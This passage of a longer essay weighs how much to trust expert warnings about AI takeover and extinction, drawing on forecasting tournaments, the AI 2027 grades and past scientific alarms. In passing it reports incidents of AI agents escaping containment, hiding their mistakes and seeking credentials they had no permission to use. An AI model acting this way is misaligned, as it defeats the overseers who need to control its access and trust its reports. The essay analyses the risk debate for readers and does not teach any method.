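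But Hinton's reply gives no reason to prefer 10% to 1% or 0.1%. In the 2025 interview he made a weaker claim, that the probability of a takeover is "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and said pretty much all the experts could agree on that. Even this overstates the agreement, since a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less.

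He told the Guardian that nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing. That is a good argument for taking a 10% risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the risk is 10%. Bus companies can estimate their risk from crash records, but nobody has comparable records for superintelligence.

### Cantrill's objection

Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer who co-founded the computer maker Oxide, thought Huang had missed a better argument. Cantrill (2026) argues in *Fool's Expertise* that Hinton makes claims far outside his field. He cites Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, which he blames on Hinton not knowing what radiologists do besides reading scans.

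Cantrill thinks this mistake is especially dangerous in discussions of catastrophes, because a catastrophe usually has a long chain of causes in several fields, and someone who understands one cause may not understand the others. When a plane crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board sends a team of specialists from many fields. By the same logic, people who fear that AI will design a pathogen should ask experts on making viruses, and people who fear AI hackers should ask security experts.

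Cantrill treats *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* as a model and gives it considerably more weight than forecasts from AI companies. Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, wrote the report. They consulted 11 of RAND's own experts: six on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. They deliberately left out AI experts.

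Cantrill is right that Hinton's work on neural networks gives him no authority on viruses. But the RAND researchers left out AI experts because they were studying what abilities AI would need to cause extinction, not predicting which abilities it will have. Whether and when AI will gain those abilities is a separate question, and AI researchers are best placed to help answer it. The RAND report therefore can't outweigh their forecasts, and a reader needs both. Cantrill's own example of a plane crash supports this, since nobody would investigate one without someone who understands aircraft.

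Cantrill's rule also applies to Huang, whose answers he found very reasonable. Dina (2026) reported in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang sees the escape of OpenAI's agents as two engineering problems: isolating the agents properly, and telling them which ways of reaching a goal are off limits. Huang pointed out that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI companies put 80% into capability. AI companies might well benefit from copying Nvidia's emphasis on verification. But chip engineers can check a design against a written specification, and nobody has a complete specification of how an AI agent should behave. Huang is extending lessons from chips to a different kind of system, which is what Cantrill criticises Hinton for doing.

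### When an expert's gut feeling is reliable

Psychologists have studied when people should trust an expert's intuition. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were often excellent. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough that the signs an expert notices reliably indicate what will happen.
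2. The expert has had long practice, with quick and clear feedback on whether each judgment was right.

When either condition fails, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right. Kahneman and Klein thought that experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't.

An AI researcher who has trained hundreds of models has seen which changes help, often within days, so their hunch that a new method will work deserves respect. But researchers have had no such practice at predicting whether AI will take over. Hinton told the Guardian that if AI takes over, people can't say "Let's rerun the game." He meant this as a reason for caution, and it is a good one, but it also means that no one, including Hinton, has been able to learn from experience how likely a takeover is.

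Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, often without knowing which are which. An AI researcher who is usually right about how experiments will turn out could easily feel just as sure about what society will be like in 2035.

These conditions apply only to intuition, so they are a good test of a number that Hinton calls a gut feeling. They are a poor test of the paper by Chan and colleagues, because others can check its argument step by step.

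Even when forecasters get feedback on their predictions about an intelligence explosion, it is hard to interpret. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), found that those who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress could both explain away contrary evidence. At the time, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress saw a problem with the software tools that developers would soon fix. AI's growing share of research tasks could also mean either that full automation is near or only that AI is finishing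 the easy tasks. Both sides could therefore watch the same results for years without learning which side was wrong.

Predictions with dates would help. The Hungarian news site 444.hu reported in *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026) that Hinton said AI's "Chernobyl" could come in 2026 or 2027. His examples were an AI attack that causes a worldwide blackout and a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. Everyone will know by the end of 2027 whether anything like that has happened. If nothing has, that won't prove Hinton wrong, since he said only that it could, but it should make people somewhat less confident in his short-term predictions.

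### Doing the work and speaking the language

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). People with contributory expertise can do a field's work, while those with interactional expertise can only discuss it competently, which they learn by talking at length with people who do it. Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. When physicists compared his written answers to questions about the field with a specialist's, most couldn't tell which were his.

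Hinton has contributory expertise in neural networks. His research doesn't make him an expert in virology or political science, although long conversations with specialists could have taught him a good deal. A layperson can't easily tell how much he has learned, but can check whether specialists in the other field contributed to the argument. Chan and colleagues do well on this test because they include an economist and a legal scholar.

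Someone who has never trained a large model can still understand the research well enough to find a flaw in a warning, so "you don't build these systems" is a weak reply to a sceptic.

Some people have contributory expertise without any credentials. Collins and Evans discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, England, where radioactive fallout from Chernobyl landed in 1986. Government scientists expected restrictions on sheep sales to last a few weeks, but they misjudged how the local soil would behave, and the restrictions lasted years. They also paid little attention to what the farmers knew about grazing on the hills. Similarly, the engineers who run power grids and payment systems probably know more than Hinton about whether an AI attack could take one down for a week.

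### Which expertise each step needs

The warning about self-improving AI combines at least five claims. The table shows what kind of knowledge helps people judge each one and where insiders have evidence that outsiders lack.

| Step | Most relevant knowledge | What insiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Machine learning | How much research AI already does at their company |
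| AI progress accelerates | Economics of innovation, machine learning | How much computing power experiments need |
| The resulting systems escape control | Machine learning, computer security | Unpublished incidents and test results |
| Society fails to adapt | Political science, law, economics | Very little, beyond how soon new systems may arrive |
| The harm is permanent | Biology and nuclear security for extinction; no established field for permanent loss of control | Nothing |

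Insiders have their biggest advantage in predicting the step where AI automates AI research. Toner and colleagues found that researchers at AI companies often use new models before the public can, while outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Companies can also track the size of the tasks their staff give to AI, how often people have to step in, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Pachocki's position is therefore a good reason to listen to him on this step.

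Even experts' impressions are less reliable than such records. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up developers today. But it is still a reason to trust a company's measurements over an employee's sense that work is speeding up.

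**AI progress accelerates.** Insiders know less about whether this will happen than their access might suggest. They can see how much of the research AI already does, but not whether it will ever do the rest, and the rest could limit the speed-up. If AI did 90% of the research instantly while people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast, and no further improvement in AI's 90% would make it any faster. Economists have studied such bottlenecks in other industries. The companies do have one important piece of evidence because they know how much computing power their experiments need.

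Faster AI research would also have to produce systems that are powerful outside AI research. Some workshop participants thought it obviously would. Others expected AI to need a lot of new data and real-world trial and error in each new field, which would give governments time to respond. Biologists and engineers know how much of their own work depends on slow experiments, and AI researchers have no special insight into that.

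**The resulting systems escape control.** Machine learning researchers study whether a system would try to escape, and security specialists study whether it could. Cantrill blames the OpenAI escape on a "pedestrian failure of containment," a kind of failure that security specialists are well qualified to judge. Companies also know about incidents that outsiders don't. NDTV Profit reported that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected behaviour, including systems that hid mistakes and sought credentials they had no permission to use. These cases are good evidence about today's models. But nobody in either field has had to contain a system smarter than they are, so their views on superintelligence are extrapolations.

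Hinton says "we only have a couple of years to adapt", according to Constantin. AI researchers can partly answer how soon the systems will arrive. But whether two years is enough depends on how quickly legislatures, courts and companies can change, which Hinton's research doesn't address.

**The harm is permanent.** RAND's approach is useful for assessing the risk of extinction, because biologists and nuclear experts can say what it would take to kill everyone. Experts in any field can say little about whether people could regain control from a superintelligence. Historians know of regimes that lasted for centuries, but all of them had human rulers, who eventually died.

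Small disagreements about the steps can produce a large disagreement about the whole. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones happen, gets a 33% chance of all five, while someone who gives each step 50% gets 3%. Neither person sounds extreme about any single step. No one has professional knowledge of all five.

A specialist in one field therefore can't establish the whole warning alone, but can sometimes refute a version of it. If economists showed that r, the returns to research effort, will stay well below 1, a software-driven intelligence explosion would not last, however good AI became at research. Other dangers would remain, since an AI system could escape control without such an explosion.

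### Are experts any better than laypeople at this?

AI researchers are better placed than laypeople to judge the individual steps that might lead to human extinction. An experienced researcher can often tell whether a new result brings automated research closer, while a layperson has no good way to do so. But some sceptics may be right that an expert's estimate of the overall probability of extinction is worth no more than anyone else's. Researchers have had no chance to practise estimating it, and their answers change with the wording of the question, as AI Impacts' surveys suggest. Similarly, seismologists can't say when the next big earthquake will strike, but they know far more than other people about where one is likely. However, they have centuries of earthquakes to learn from, and AI researchers have no comparable record.

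AI researchers are the best placed to judge automated research, but economists and security specialists are better placed to judge some of the other steps. The usual reply to these sceptics, that nobody can judge the danger better than AI researchers, is therefore only partly true. Even the best-placed person may not know enough to give a useful probability. If the leading experts are guessing, people should consider a wide range of probabilities instead of adopting one expert's guess. That range shouldn't reassure them, because it allows for a serious risk and doesn't support Huang's 0%.

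The workshop participants reached a similar position. They disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that one is possible and that preparations should start now. They included policy experts and forecasters as well as AI researchers, so they resembled Cantrill's team of accident investigators more than the signers of an open letter do. But they chose to attend, so self-selection is a problem for them too.

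## How accurate have past predictions and warnings been?

Both the people who warn about AI and the sceptics have mixed records. The founders of AI expected human-level machines decades too early, while sceptics have several times said AI couldn't do something shortly before it did. In recent forecasting tournaments, most people underestimated how fast AI would improve. But nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, and accurate forecasts about next year's models are only weak evidence that someone can predict it.

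Track record is the last of Goldman's five tests and probably the easiest for a layperson to apply, since checking whether a prediction came true seldom requires training in AI. The test only works if the prediction is specific enough to be proven wrong.

### Early promises of human-level AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

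Hardly anyone knew more about AI than these three. They had watched computers go from arithmetic to proving theorems in a few years, and they assumed that progress on the rest of intelligence would be about as fast. But recognising a cup turned out to be much harder for a computer than proving a theorem.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whether it was made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and to predicted dates that had already passed without human-level AI.

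The collection of predictions can't be representative, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date. It is still good evidence that experts couldn't predict when human-level AI would arrive, which is a reason to distrust precise dates in today's warnings. It isn't evidence that human-level AI is far away now, because a new prediction can be right even if earlier ones were wrong.

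### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Cantrill describes this as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021, which overstates what Hinton said.

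The advice was still bad. In 2025, American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record, but struggled to fill vacancies. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

Data support Cantrill's explanation that radiologists do much more than interpret images. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A program that read every scan instantly and perfectly would have left them with almost two thirds of their work. Most actual programs could detect only a few conditions, and they often did worse on scans from hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. And when doctors can get scans read faster, they tend to order more of them.

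In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is partly fair, since image analysis did improve a great deal. But his worst mistake was about hospitals, which he had never studied, so the episode is more relevant to his claim that society has only a couple of years to adapt than to his views on what AI will be able to do.

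Critics who cite only Hinton's famous failed prediction about radiologists are choosing their evidence. That prediction is a single case, and Hinton was right about neural networks, which he worked on for decades while most AI researchers considered them a dead end.

### Things AI would never do

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing but play chess. That same year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, but it took 19.

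LeCun made a similar mistake on a podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a language model would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Models were answering such questions correctly little more than a year later. In March 2022 Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning has since improved enormously, but the essay's complaint that these systems are unreliable has proved more accurate than its title.

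Sceptics tend to go wrong when they say a machine can't do a task because it requires real understanding, and someone then builds a machine that does it another way. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust claims that AI will never do something, but they don't show that machines now have real understanding. Sceptics have also been right, as when they doubted that AI would quickly replace hospital radiologists.

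### Superforecasters against specialists

Either side can pick anecdotes like these to suit its case. A forecasting tournament avoids this by asking everyone the same questions in advance. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Of these, 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and 80 were superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments on many subjects.

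*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the forecasting worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Finally, the organisers merged superforecaster groups with expert groups so that each side had to face the other's arguments. They offered prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

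In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to the Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that four months of debate did not materially change either side's views. Some participants later blamed the format, in which people often waited a week or more for a written reply. Many experts also had less chance to be persuaded because 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

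Neither median is very reliable. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so some of the disagreement may come from a general sense of how dangerous the world is. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in X") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by the format, but nobody tested how much less.

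By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so.

| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
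| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, even though the experts did better on those in this table. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Individuals in both groups also did worse than a simple formula that extended the current trend. The four AI results aren't independent failures, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

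In an earlier experiment with similar results, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. This is modest evidence in favour of AI researchers' judgement on the subject they know best.

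The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that could replace people in most mental work. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both groups made these forecasts in 2022, along with other AI forecasts that proved too low, so the low probabilities aren't reliable reassurance.

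### The grades for *AI 2027*

Forecasters who expect fast progress also have a record. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It contains many details that people can check, which is rare among warnings.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that events had moved at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, a figure later revised to about 75%. In mid-2025, models scored 74.5% on a test of fixing software bugs, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI 2027 was about right in predicting that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and that few people would use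 them as personal assistants.

They graded their own work, but they seem to have done it honestly. Averaging their individual predictions would have given them 75% at the time, but they chose the lower figure because they thought it was a better measure. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. Other forecasters were too optimistic about the same software test. Respondents to a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the best model got 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

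Kokotajlo's own forecasts have since moved in both directions.

| Date of forecast | What he expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with a median somewhat later |
| January 2026 | Full automation of coding in late 2029 (median) |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding in mid-2028 (median) |
| August 2026 | A 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 |

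The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the forecast dates clearly swung. In January, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* presented Kokotajlo as an expert who had changed his mind and reported that his team now expected superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier again in April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected.

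The November change, the most dramatic, is based mainly on a report by METR, four of whose researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that the speed-up from AI alone would then make progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

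Outsiders can't check much of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, citing the risk of helping competitors. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than *AI 2027* predicted, and that the gap widened between June and October. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they looked at. The blogger Zvi is sympathetic to the warnings, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

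Even the most aggressive version of the team's own model, less than three months old, had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up this large. So if METR is right, the team overestimated progress in 2025 and underestimated it in 2026. *AI 2027* could still be roughly right about the year, but partly because these two errors cancelled out. Kokotajlo's team deserves credit for publishing forecasts that can be proved wrong and for revising them openly, but its dates are still not reliable to within a couple of years.

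*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* had a similar gap. It graded *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. As of June 2026, it found AI revenue behind his rough projection but could not yet judge his main claims, including AGI by 2027 and an intelligence explosion by 2029.

### Why short-term accuracy is weak evidence about extinction

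The tournament's organisers hoped to use forecasting accuracy to help judge whose estimates of extinction risk to trust, but so far this hasn't worked. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter was not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

The participants most and least concerned about AI had made largely similar predictions for 45 shorter-term indicators, so the results could do little to show which side was right. They disagreed about what would happen once AI became very capable, and someone could accurately predict scores on mathematics tests for ten years without knowing whether people could keep control of a superintelligence.

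Waiting until 2100 would barely help either. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, and AI has not caused extinction by then. The experts had given this outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%, so the reader should favour the superforecasters by only about 51 to 49. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

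Short-term accuracy matters for the earlier steps in the argument, such as how fast AI will improve. A superforecaster who thought extinction unlikely because AI would improve slowly has lost that reason and should revise the estimate. But AI's performance at the Mathematical Olympiad is not evidence about whether people will keep control of AI, so it gives no reason to revise an estimate based on people keeping control.

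### Warnings in other sciences

Scientists in other fields have raised alarms for decades, and some of those alarms are old enough to judge.

**Ozone.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers called this speculation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica that nobody had predicted, so the original warning had been too mild. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut use of the gases, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

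Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 climate model projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did after the team corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other climate influences. Climate scientists could make accurate projections because they had well-tested physics relating greenhouse gases to the amount of warming, and nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence.

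**Recombinant DNA.** In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. The next year, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules. The experiments proved much safer than they had feared, and the US authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. This is the closest parallel to AI because the scientists who gave the warning were doing the research themselves.

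**Population.** In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions, but not hundreds of millions, largely because farmers grew far more food. Ehrlich was an expert on butterflies, and his mistake was mostly about agriculture and economics.

Programmers warned about the Year 2000 bug, in which software that stored years as two digits would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs were the reason.

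Nobody can calculate a success rate from these famous cases, because warnings usually become famous by being spectacularly right or wrong. The European Environment Agency published a more systematic review in 2013, in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner found 88 cases in the literature that other writers had called false alarms. They concluded that only four involved governments regulating a danger that turned out not to need it: a 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign in the US, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight.

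The 88 cases were ones that critics had complained about, not a sample of all warnings, so four out of 88 isn't a rate of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner also excluded alarms that had never led to regulation, some of which may have been false. They judged the evidence in other cases to be still unclear. Their review shows that critics of precaution often call something a false alarm when it wasn't one, so it is worth checking such a claim before using it against AI researchers.

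### When the disaster doesn't happen

A warning can fail to come true because it was wrong or because people acted on it, and the outcome alone doesn't show which. The Year 2000 bug is the standard example. Judging whether those warnings were right requires knowing what would have happened without the software repairs.

Sometimes other evidence helps show whether a warning was accurate. Chemists understood how chlorine destroys ozone and could measure it in the atmosphere, so they could calculate what continued use of the gases would have done. In their simulations, about two thirds of the ozone layer disappeared by 2065. For the Year 2000 bug, people compared countries. Italy and Russia had prepared much less than the US and had few serious problems, which suggests some of the spending was unnecessary. But they depended less on computers and could use repairs that American companies had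 already paid for. Biologists had the best evidence, because they relaxed their own rules, did the experiments in huge numbers, and saw no outbreaks.

Ehrlich can't use this defence. He wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs", so even if better crops prevented them, his prediction failed.

One small example from AI is OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, an early language model, which looks false or at best premature. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Since the model was by then freely available, caution can't explain the lack of harm after that date.

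Nobody could safely run that test on a superintelligence. If governments or companies slow AI development and nothing terrible happens, those who gave the warnings will say the slowdown worked, and sceptics will say it was never needed. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues already has this problem. It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if one happens and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong.

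### Hinton's "Chernobyl"

Hinton's easiest prediction to score comes from an interview the Guardian published on 3 November 2026, according to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* quotes him as saying, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." The Hungarian site 444 translated this as something that could happen, but in English he said it would happen by the end of 2027. He also told Channel 4 News that such an event will come, apparently without giving a date, according to Dir.bg's *Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде*.

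Mediafax reported that he compared the attack on Hugging Face to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He saw the attack as a warning before the real disaster he expects, either a blackout or a week-long financial shutdown.

This is much easier to score than most warnings. In the same month, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown, according to Mother Jones. If neither happens by May 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because a reasonable chance is not a certainty.

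Hinton's version still needs rules for judging whether it came true, preferably set before anything happens. He didn't say how many people would have to lose power, or whether criminals using AI as a tool would count as well as AI agents acting on their own. The cause may also take time to establish. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, people immediately suspected a cyberattack, and investigators needed months to explain what had happened. If a blackout occurred in December 2027, its cause might not be known until well into 2028.

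If the deadline passes with no such event, Hinton will have been wrong, even if power companies and banks prevented an attack that nobody heard about, because he made no exception for good defences. It would be his second well-known miss from expecting AI to affect the world too soon. If the event does happen, people should take his short-term warnings about AI and security more seriously. It would be much weaker support for his 10% to 20% estimate, because he was describing a disaster that he said "we could recover from".

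## Do the warners' interests and shared sources make their warnings weaker or stronger evidence?

A warning is weaker evidence when the speaker gains by giving it and stronger when the speaker loses by it. Many warnings about AI benefit the speaker, and a few harm the speaker. Shared sources mostly make the warnings weaker evidence, because people who rely on the same information can all be wrong for the same reason. A letter with a thousand signatures may therefore provide only about as much evidence as ten independent opinions.

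### How much one warning should change a reader's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a warning is as evidence. It is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability that they would give it if the danger isn't real. If the ratio is 1, the speaker is equally likely to give the warning in either case, so it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

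Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19. A warning that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or a probability of about 9.5%. The table compares this warner with two other speakers. All the numbers are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
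|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no particular stake | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 9.5% |
| Gains by warning anyway | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6% |
| Pays a price for warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 24% |

People who stand to lose by warning are the least likely to do it, but their warnings are the strongest evidence because they would rarely give them without a real danger. A warning from someone who benefits from giving it still raises the reader's belief in the danger slightly.

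Nobody knows these probabilities for real speakers. The calculation is useful mainly because it leads the reader to ask whether a person would have said the same thing if there were no danger, which is a better question than whether the person is biased.

Interests can also distort the judgment of honest people. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could have arisen without any researcher lying.

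### Do warnings help to sell AI?

In 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing", because businesses may worry about falling behind if they don't use a technology powerful enough to end humanity. Calo also thought discussing a distant catastrophe cost companies much less than fixing the errors, bias and job losses AI was already causing. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, the linguist Emily Bender similarly called the statement "a media stunt" that made the technology look more powerful than it was.

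Calo thought most of the signers were genuinely concerned, but he expected action on extinction risk to amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. That fits the one-sentence statement of 2023, which made no specific demands, but not the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, since a ban would stop companies from building what they hope to sell. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement but were not among the signers of the 2025 call when it came out. Marketing therefore explains the company heads' warnings better than those of the academics who want a ban.

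Another charge is regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Safety rules that are a nuisance to a trillion-dollar company could bankrupt a start-up. In January 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang suggested that companies asking governments for heavier regulation may not be acting in society's best interests, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*. By September he was telling CBS that AI leaders who talk about doomsday "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", although, as Hong reports, he added that he didn't know their motives. He had also changed his charge, saying these leaders weren't asking for more laws but "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have".

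In a hostile opinion piece, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Charles Wilcox (2026) argues that Anthropic uses fear to win restrictions that would hurt its competitors. He cites the company's campaign for limits on chip exports to China and its suspicion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Safety groups accuse Anthropic of weakening regulation. Both charges could be true, since a company could want rules that are easy for it and hard for its rivals.

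This is a good reason to examine closely any law that an AI company proposes. But it is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous, because a company would try to shape the rules in its favour either way. It also hardly applies to Hinton or Bengio, who don't run an AI company that such rules could protect.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

The usual reply to these charges is that some people gave up money or a job to warn. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. That removed one obvious conflict of interest. But he was 75 and could afford to retire, so he gave up less by leaving than most researchers would. He also has a personal stake in people believing that neural networks will change the world, although he will get some of the blame if he is right about the danger.

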